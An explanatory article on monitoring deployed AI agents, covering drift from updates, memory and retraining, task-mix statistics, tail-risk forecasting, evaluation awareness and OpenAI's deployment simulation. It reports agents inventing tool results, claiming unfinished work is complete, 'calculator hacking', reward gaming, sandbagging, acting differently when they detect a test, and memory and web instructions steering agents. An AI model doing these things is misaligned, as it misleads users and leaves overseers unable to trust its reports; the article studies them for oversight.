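# Monitoring how AI agents behave after release

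## What can change after an AI agent is released

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools, such as by running code, browsing the web or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Companies test their agents before release, but the agent people use a few months later is rarely exactly the one that was tested. Its developers rewrite its instructions, its memory fills with notes from earlier work, new customers bring new kinds of task, and the outside services it relies on are updated. Monitoring after release means gathering evidence about what an agent does in real use, working out whether its behaviour has changed, and deciding whether the change matters.

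The word "agent" has no agreed definition. The definition above follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a login page that accepts an empty password. The request goes to a Claude language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the faulty file by itself. The scaffold, the software around the model, carries out the tool calls that the model writes and returns the results. It also supplies standing instructions (the system prompt), passes on the programmer's request and, in some products, stores notes for later sessions. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the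 AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how loosely the field uses both words. Anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

An agent fixing a login page may take a dozen steps, such as reading some files, editing one, running the tests, seeing a failure and editing again. The session record logs these steps, including the user's messages, the tool calls and their outputs. Where available, it also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation, so the model can later look up why it made an edit. Production traffic is the real requests that a released system receives, rather than the tasks that test designers write.

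Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, add a level above the agent called the "deployed system". It includes the other agents and human operators around the agent, and the organisation they all work in. Changes can occur at any of these levels.

### Five sources of change

The most obvious source of change is the agent's provider. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to Claude Code in March and April 2026, when users began to complain that the agent had got worse. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium to shorten waiting times. On 26 March it shipped an update that was meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because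 of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the agent worked with less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop.

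None of these three changes altered the models' weights. Anthropic confirmed that its API, through which outside developers reach the same models, was unaffected. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, and together they looked like a vague general decline that the company at first found hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

Providers also replace the model. Anthropic released the length limit of 16 April alongside Claude Opus 4.7, a new model that tends to write more than its predecessor, so users of Claude Code could get new weights and a new instruction on the same day, under the same product name. Providers can change default settings too. Anthropic has since made "auto mode", which replaces the user's step-by-step approval, the default on most plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as one reason that users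 were already approving 97% of permission prompts.

An agent can also change through its own experience. GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, has a memory feature that GitHub (2026) described in January. When Copilot finds a fact that seems useful for later work (for example, that a version number must match in three files), it stores a short note with references to the supporting lines of code. At the start of a later session, the scaffold adds recent notes to the prompt, and the agent has instructions to check the cited lines before relying on a note. Because the model reads the notes as text, its weights don't need to change. In GitHub's A/B test, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it had none. GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers in March, with notes expiring after 28 days (GitHub, *Copilot Memory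 now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). However, *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that biased memories distorted tool use in every model tested.

Further training after release alters the model's weights. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Composer model this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version, converts their responses into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so a customer who uses the agent in the morning and again in the evening may be using two different models.

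Users and their tasks also change, even if nobody changes the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over that period. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. A test suite built around debugging would have matched about a third of the interactive work in October, but less than a fifth by April. A language model categorized each session from its record. Anthropic checked the labels against automatic logs and found, for instance, that over 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did include code changes.

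The tools an agent calls are updated on their own schedules. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a program called an MCP server offers a list of tools. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) examined the server that lets agents work with GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. They sent two versions of the server the same request to create a repository, without specifying whether it should be private. Version 1.3.0 requested a public repository, while version 1.4.0, which GitHub published on 17 June 2026, requested a private one. The problem can be worse if the version changes while a call awaits approval. A model may read the newer version's tool description and correctly leave the privacy field blank, but an operator may then roll the server back before a person approves the call.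 When Kim and Kang staged that sequence with a recorder in place of the real service, every waiting call requested a public repository. Calls that explicitly specified a private repository requested one under both versions. They also found tools whose behaviour changed while their descriptions stayed the same, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the change.

The tools available to agents often change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the version histories of 515 MCP servers and found that 54.6% of the tools in the first versions had been altered or removed by the latest. It simulated such changes to measure their effect on agents, because old versions of real servers often no longer run. On the altered servers, GPT-5.4 did 13.7% worse at completing tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4% worse. Added or modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing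 redundant tools made almost no difference. The simulation cannot show how often deployed agents encounter changes of that size.

The websites an agent uses can also change after its release. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that shows web agents the same kinds of site in several designs, includes an online shop whose pages average 4.4 interactive elements in the sparsest version and 34.7 in the fullest. Websites can also contain instructions for agents. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, many of which run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that joining the network adds an entry to the agent's list of recurring tasks. The agent then regularly fetches an instruction file from the Moltbook site and follows it, so editing that file changes what the agents do.

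Other agents are the last source of change. When Cursor put many coding agents to work on one project with no hierarchy, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress. Cursor later added that no agent took on the project as a whole. The company then divided the agents into planners, which set out the work, and workers, which did it. Cursor was testing ways to organise agents, and a product released to customers may behave differently. One agent can also influence another indirectly. In Copilot, the agent that reviews code may store a note about how a project names its log files, and the agent that writes code may read the note weeks later and follow the same convention.

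Only two of these changes, replacing the model and training it further, require new weights. The rest can happen while the weights stay the same. A record of which model version was running is therefore weak evidence that an agent is still the one its developers tested. Richard and colleagues make a related criticism of current practice, in which a declared change to the software triggers a new round of tests. An agent's memory could grow for six months without triggering new tests, because that growth is not a declared change.

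### Drift, adaptation and change of mix

Drift is a lasting change in how an agent behaves, whatever its cause. Claude Code drifted when Anthropic shortened its answers. Adaptation is drift that comes from the agent's own experience, through stored memory or further training, so Copilot's notes and Composer's retraining both count as adaptation. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) uses "behavioral drift" only for change that grows out of an agent's ongoing interaction, which is close to adaptation as defined here. As the paper points out, saving a version of the agent's first prompt preserves only a starting point, so an operator who wants to explain later behaviour also needs the history of what the agent took in.

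A change of mix is a change in which users or tasks an agent serves. It can move an average even though the agent has not changed at all. The arithmetic is short:

overall failure rate = sum over task types of (share of tasks × failure rate)

Suppose a coding agent fails on 1% of simple tasks and 6% of hard ones. Hard tasks make up 20% of its work at first and 40% later.

| Task type | Failure rate | Share at first | Contribution | Share later | Contribution |
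|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1% | 80% | 0.8 points | 60% | 0.6 points |
| Hard | 6% | 20% | 1.2 points | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Overall | | | 2.0% | | 3.0% |

The overall rate has gone up by half even though the agent has not changed, so someone who watches only the last row would look for a fault that does not exist.

A shift in the mix of tasks can also hide a real change in the agent. If hard tasks again grow to 40% of the total, but the agent improves and fails on 3.5% of them instead of 6%, the overall failure rate is 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0%, the same as before. In both cases, the error can be avoided by comparing failure rates within each task type or by recomputing the overall rate with the old shares. With the original 80/20 split, the improved agent's rate would be 1.5%.

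Success rates differ enough between novices and more experienced users that a change in the mix of users can noticeably shift an agent's overall rate. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a language model judged that the user had got what they wanted and the record contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. After adjustment for the kind of work and several other factors, 15% of sessions with novices were verified successes, compared with 28–33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or better. Assuming a rate of 30% for the second group, an increase in novices' share of sessions from 10% to 30% would lower the overall rate from 28.5% to 25.5%, even if the agent did not change.

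Anthropic's figures may include such a case. In its study of autonomy, the length of Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The company tentatively attributes the decline to a doubling in the number of users between January and mid-February, and to people switching from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays. It says it cannot measure these influences separately.

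The formula can split the change in an average into a part due to shares and a part due to rates, but it cannot show what caused either. The split also depends on the task types. If the tasks labelled "hard" become harder, the failure rate within that group rises, and the result looks like drift. The mix of tasks may also change because the agent changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, in the middle of the seven months in which debugging's share fell, and people who find an agent more capable may well bring it different work.

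### What an alarm leaves open

If an operator has ruled out a change in the mix of tasks the agent is given, and statistical tests have ruled out chance, then the agent's behavior has really changed. The change may or may not be a fault.

A flaw in the reward at one point led Cursor's Composer model to ask users more clarifying questions before it edited their code, which most people would call careful. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and code it never wrote could not earn a penalty, so training had favoured asking a question whenever an edit looked risky. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Jackson and colleagues had not caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Anthropic, by contrast, deliberately trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and regards such pauses as a useful form of oversight. A detector that counted clarifying questions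 would therefore raise the same alarm for both companies, although only Cursor would have a fault to fix.

In a test of customer-service agents, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while handling a flight booking. It failed by the written criteria, although the customer got a better outcome than the expected answer would have given. An airline would have to decide whether it wants more of this behaviour.

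Sometimes an investigator can't tell from an agent's output why its behavior changed. Richard and colleagues imagine a military planning system that reorders its priorities during an operation. It may be responding to new intelligence, as its commanders want, or it may have misread their intent. The new list of priorities can be identical in both cases, so the investigator has to find out what led to it.

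## Four views of where evidence about a deployed agent should come from

People in the field disagree about where investigators should get evidence of why an agent's behaviour changed. Some would put most of their effort into realistic tests before release. Others would watch the agent in use, have outsiders check the developer's monitoring, or limit what an agent may learn once customers have it.

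Many people hold more than one of these views and differ mainly in emphasis. Researchers at OpenAI have argued both for realistic tests and for studying real use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements the company signed with four outside assessors in November 2026. Apollo Research, one of the four, tests models for covert misbehaviour before release and also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors agents as they work.

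### Realistic tests before release

In a conventional safety test, designers write difficult prompts to see whether they can make a model misbehave. A failure shows that the behaviour is possible, but gives little information about its prevalence, the fraction of sessions in which it occurs. The OpenAI researchers behind deployment simulation, in which a new model continues conversations that users had with an older one, want tests that forecast prevalence before release. The developer can then fix faults before customers encounter them. By comparing forecasts with outcomes over several releases, it also learns how far to trust its tests. The researchers would keep conventional tests too, because ordinary traffic contains few of the hostile requests those tests cover.

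The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code somewhat supports this view, because a test that could detect the harm existed but Anthropic ran it too late.

People who rely on such forecasts accept that they are testing on yesterday's requests. A task that no user has yet brought to the agent can't appear in a replay. Agents are also harder to replay than chatbots, because the files, websites and services they use have to respond as they would have in reality, and OpenAI's researchers use a second model to imitate those responses. Rare behaviour is a further difficulty. If an agent does something harmful in one session per million, the chance of seeing it at least once in a replay of 100,000 sessions is

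1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. A product that handles 100 million sessions would produce around 100 such cases.

The most damaging result would be a forecast that failed because the model had recognised the test. Apollo Research warns that a model with evaluation awareness (recognition that it is probably being tested) and a capacity for deception may behave well in tests and differently in use. When Apollo assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it measured significantly less misbehaviour than in earlier models. However, remarks about possibly being in a test were also much more common in Argon's output, which lowered Apollo's confidence in the improvement. The remarks do not refute the improvement, and settling the matter would require comparing Argon's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real sessions.

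### Continuous observation of real use

Anthropic's researchers argue that the model, the user and the product together determine how independently an agent works. The model may stop to ask a question, the user may let it run or interrupt it, and the product's settings control which actions need approval. They write that an agent's independence "cannot be fully characterized by pre-deployment evaluations alone", and they urge developers to invest in monitoring after release.

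They illustrate the gap with a test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted, and only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and a model may work much faster. Still, METR's test involves no users, so it can't show how much freedom users give the agent.

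Sheahan (2026), who works at OpenAI, argues more broadly in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures are "unknown unknowns" that arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. In one of her cases, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant particular cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows, without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user ran the code and reported that all the data had gone. A tester could easily write a test for this case now, but would have had to think of it beforehand to catch the failure before release. Sheahan finds such cases with model judges, which are language models that read records of past conversations and label what went wrong.

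NIST, the US standards institute, also supports this view. It considers monitoring after release crucial for confirming that a system works reliably in real conditions, for tracking unforeseen outputs and for noticing unexpected consequences. It says the methods are still "nascent and scattered".

When a developer relies on real use for evidence, a user may suffer a failure before the developer learns of it, as the owner of the spreadsheet did. Privacy also limits what the developer can learn afterwards. Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying sessions, so they relied on labels produced by Claude and checked these against internal data where they could. Their software also discards any cluster of activity that involves too few customers. This protects those customers, but it would also hide a failure confined to a handful of them, and finding rare failures is a large part of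 the reason for watching real use.

Anthropic sees even less of the agents that other companies build on its models. It studied 998,481 tool calls made through its API, but had no reliable way to group them into sessions. It also could not always tell real work from tests, and several of the clusters it rated riskiest appeared to be security evaluations.

If Sheahan is right, observation should keep revealing kinds of failure that nobody had written a test for. If a serious search found none across several releases in a row, that would be strong evidence against her view. The case for watching real use would also be weaker if developers collected the evidence but could not interpret it, as happened for a time with the complaints about Claude Code.

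### Outside checks on the developer's monitoring

A monitor is a system that reviews an agent's work as it happens or soon after, and raises alerts. Usually the company that built the agent also chooses the monitor, reads the alerts and decides what to publish. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside the companies. They want independent evaluators to test whether the monitors cover every place agents run, would catch an agent acting against its developer, and can themselves be trusted.

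Their worry has grown more pressing this year. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, interviewed 25 experts for a report in May on how oversight might weaken. In December, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also written that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing" (quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*).

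Outsiders can check little of this from a finished model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as how a company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo proposes embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators work inside the developer. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to have access equivalent to that of senior employees doing comparable work, and pay that does not depend on what they find. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, as well as three leaders of Transluce, another of OpenAI's four assessors. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the work be continuous, with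 detailed public reports at least every quarter.

Much of this argument is about agents that companies use internally, often before release, and it applies only partly to agents that customers use. The access proposed in the open letter excludes customers' sensitive data, so an evaluator with all of that access might still be unable to read the session in which a released agent went wrong.

Developers who accept outside checks have to open confidential systems to people they don't employ, and the public gets an edited account. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed from a report, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also has a commercial interest, since a company that stops trusting its own monitor might buy Apollo's product, Watcher.

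These checks would be hard to justify if evaluators with good access looked several times and never found anything the developer had missed or withheld. A single clean report would be much weaker evidence against them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

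### Limits on learning after release

An assessment covers only the version of an agent that the assessors examined. Once the agent has learned from its work, customers are using a version that nobody has assessed. On this view, the developer should either restrict the learning or test the agent again.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes the legal version of the argument, concluding that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act. Agents that screen job applicants count as high-risk. Suppose one keeps notes on which candidates managers liked, and after some months it ranks applicants differently. If the provider cannot tell which notes caused the change, it has no good way to show that the agent still meets the standard it met at the start.

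The Act's definition of an AI system expressly mentions adaptiveness after deployment, and learning that the provider foresaw and documented in the first assessment can continue. An unforeseen change that affects compliance is a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues identify the boundary between the two as a difficulty specific to agents, and as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on it. Most coding agents would fall outside the high-risk rules.

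In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. With each of the seven models they tried, the agent carried out more of those requests than before, although the weights had not changed. They attribute this to the stored notes, from which an agent learns how to get things done but nothing about when to refuse. A developer therefore can't skip re-testing just because everything in the memory looks harmless.

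Neither group goes as far as the strict position. Zhao and colleagues ask for "more principled strategies" of adaptation, and Nannini and colleagues raise a legal objection only to drift that the provider cannot trace.

Restricting learning makes agents less useful. Going by GitHub's test, switching off Copilot's memory would mean about seven fewer accepted changes in every hundred. Re-testing is also hard to fit in. Composer's five-hour training cycle leaves time for automatic regression tests but hardly any for a full assessment. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store examples of refusals in memory, the agents did less harm but also turned down more harmless requests.

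The best evidence against special rules for agents that learn would be a long comparison between them and otherwise identical agents with frozen memories. If both groups drifted equally far from their test results because of new tools, new users and product updates, there would be no more reason to worry about learning than about those other causes. Claude Code's decline in the spring is weak evidence against such rules, since a ban on learning would have prevented none of its causes.

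### The questions on which they part

Much of the disagreement is about how well tests predict behaviour after release. A developer whose forecasts are usually accurate can use observation mainly to check them, but one whose forecasts are often wrong has to release the agent to get the main evidence. Even accurate forecasts may go out of date, and this happens sooner the faster agents learn and users change how they supervise them. People who disagree about the pace of these changes will therefore also disagree about how often to test.

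Observation is also open to doubt. Sheahan's method depends on users reacting to failures and on model judges working out what happened, but a user who never notices a mistake may leave satisfied. Even with accurate labels, a rise from 20 failures in 1,000 sessions one month to 23 in the next 1,000 is almost no evidence about whether the agent has changed, because chance alone often produces a difference that large. The developer also holds nearly all the session records, so it is unsettled who else can verify its answers to any of these questions.

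## How well tests before release predict behaviour after release

A popular product handles far more sessions than any developer can test, so a failure too rare to appear in tests could still happen thousands of times after release.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose an agent fails in each session with probability p, independently of the other sessions. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that still fits reasonably well with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

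(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.03%, which still allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million sessions. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't establish that. To lower the bound to one failure per million sessions, a developer would need three million clean tests.

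Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. It has appeared in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to also ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters in tests of agents too, because the bound doubles to 6/n if a model judge catches only half of the failures.

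The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of work as real sessions. Ten thousand rewordings of a hundred situations provide less evidence than ten thousand separate situations. If a coding agent passes every coding test, the rule still gives no upper limit on how often it will fail when customers ask it to send email.

### Forecasting the worst query

Counting only passes and failures loses information, because some of the queries that passed came much closer to failing than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour in question, here 0.001.

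Jones and colleagues measure this probability for a few hundred or a thousand queries and look at how the largest values grow as they include more queries. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel. For high scores, the fraction of queries that score above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

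log(fraction of queries above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to fractions of queries far too small for the test to contain, such as one in 100,000.

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is 1.5. The forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is then 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and for the worst in 100,000 it is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. A developer whose worst test query fails once in 10,000 attempts should therefore expect 100,000 queries in real use to include one that fails about once in 60.

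The main experiment asked older Claude models for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That margin is wide, but still narrow enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. Across all their settings, their forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release the model.

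To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which leaves out responses that give the same instructions in other words. Jones and colleagues also tested choices closer to those an agent makes. They gave a model 100,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. The forecasts were again better than the simpler method's, but a model may act differently when it has real tools than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

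The method assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as test queries and are only more numerous. But attackers change their requests when the old ones fail, and customers find new uses for a product. Jones and colleagues did not study either kind of change. Their forecasts also cover at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas a popular product might receive a million times as many queries as were used to test it.

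In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address the amount of sampling needed to measure accurately how likely a query is to elicit a harmful answer. They first show that one answer per query is not enough. Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

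Nobody can afford 10,000 answers to every query, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity, collect answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write a given harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all the sampled answers estimates how often the original model would fail. These estimates matched the brute-force figures with 10–20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

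Using estimates that need little computation, researchers could measure how much the wording of a request matters. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one of 25 rewordings, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the chance was 19%. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from that rewording by a factor of about 200,000.

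Estimates over many queries were more accurate. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were fairly accurate. However, they split the requests at random, so both groups contained versions of the same 309 originals, and real users' requests would differ more from the test set. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. A coding agent that works for an hour would be much harder to assess this way.

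### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations also assume that a model responds to a query in a test as it would to the same query from a customer. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, can make this assumption false and make an agent look safer than it is.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.5% of the sessions that it takes for tests and in 4% of those that it takes for real. If it recognises 80% of tests, the developer measures a rate of

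0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.2%

If the agent wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real sessions, its rate after release is about 3.8%, more than three times the 1.2% measured in tests. More tests would not help, because they would only measure the 1.2% more precisely.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model records of both kinds and asked, in several ways, whether the interaction came from a test. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "looks like a test" score than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

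A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Researchers often look for remarks about testing in the chain of thought. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Counting remarks can miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity, so the models represented the difference whether or not they wrote about it.

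A model's recognition that it is being tested can make results too unfavourable as well as too favourable. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation is real, or deliberately do poorly on a test of its abilities. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's awareness of being tested. The size and direction of the effect on safety differed between models, although models that mention a test often behave more safely.

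What the model thinks the test is for may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) contrasts a model that suspects a check of whether it can follow formatting rules with one that suspects a check of whether it obeys safety guidelines. The total number of remarks about testing can rise or fall without a matching change in the safety-related ones. A developer who trains away remarks about formatting tests could therefore report less evaluation awareness even though its safety tests are no more trustworthy. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on 37 open models and similarly concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

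### Deployment simulation

Building the test from real conversations is one way to get around both unrepresentative queries and evaluation awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-step procedure for doing this. Its main case is the "Thinking" version of GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT in March 2026.

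1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it. The part they keep is called the prefix.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
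4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze a grader for each one. A grader is a model judge with a fixed written prompt. The fraction of replies it flags is the forecast of how often the behaviour will occur after release.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Freezing the graders matters because a developer who reworded them after release might bring the results closer to the forecast, even unintentionally.

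Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing tool results, claiming to have finished incomplete work, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The study excluded business customers, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results concern a chatbot with some tools.

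### How the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, in the nine content categories where this was possible. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

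The gap between the simulation and Challenging Prompts is partly due to one category, extremism. Challenging Prompts produced no unsafe answers about extremism from any of the models, so it predicted no change, and all three extremism cases counted as misses. Without those cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10. A test set that can no longer distinguish between models has a real weakness, but the simulation's advantage on the remaining cases is small, and there are only ten of them. Most of the cases also come from earlier releases, which the researchers simulated after the fact.

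The simulation also predicts actual rates. Over three releases, half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But many rates barely change between models, so a developer could forecast well by assuming that the old rate will continue.

Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance, and the simulation did not win it. For GPT-5.4, it beat the old rate in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. The statistical test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three. These rates, per 100,000 replies, show how uneven the forecasts were:

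| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting facts it indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

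The simulation did best in the first row, where it predicted a threefold rise that no one could have predicted from the old rate. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking. It forecast that the rate would fall to less than a sixth of its old level, but the rate more than tripled and ended up 21 times higher than predicted. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the old rate to the rate after release in 8 of 11 categories. For the others, it was closer in only 3 of 9. OpenAI reasonably argues that developers most need to predict the large changes, but a developer learns which rates have changed only after release. Before release it has only a forecast of a large change, and the table includes one such forecast that was almost exactly right and another that was badly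 wrong. A predicted jump is therefore a good reason to read the flagged replies and look for a cause, but not to rely on the predicted rate.

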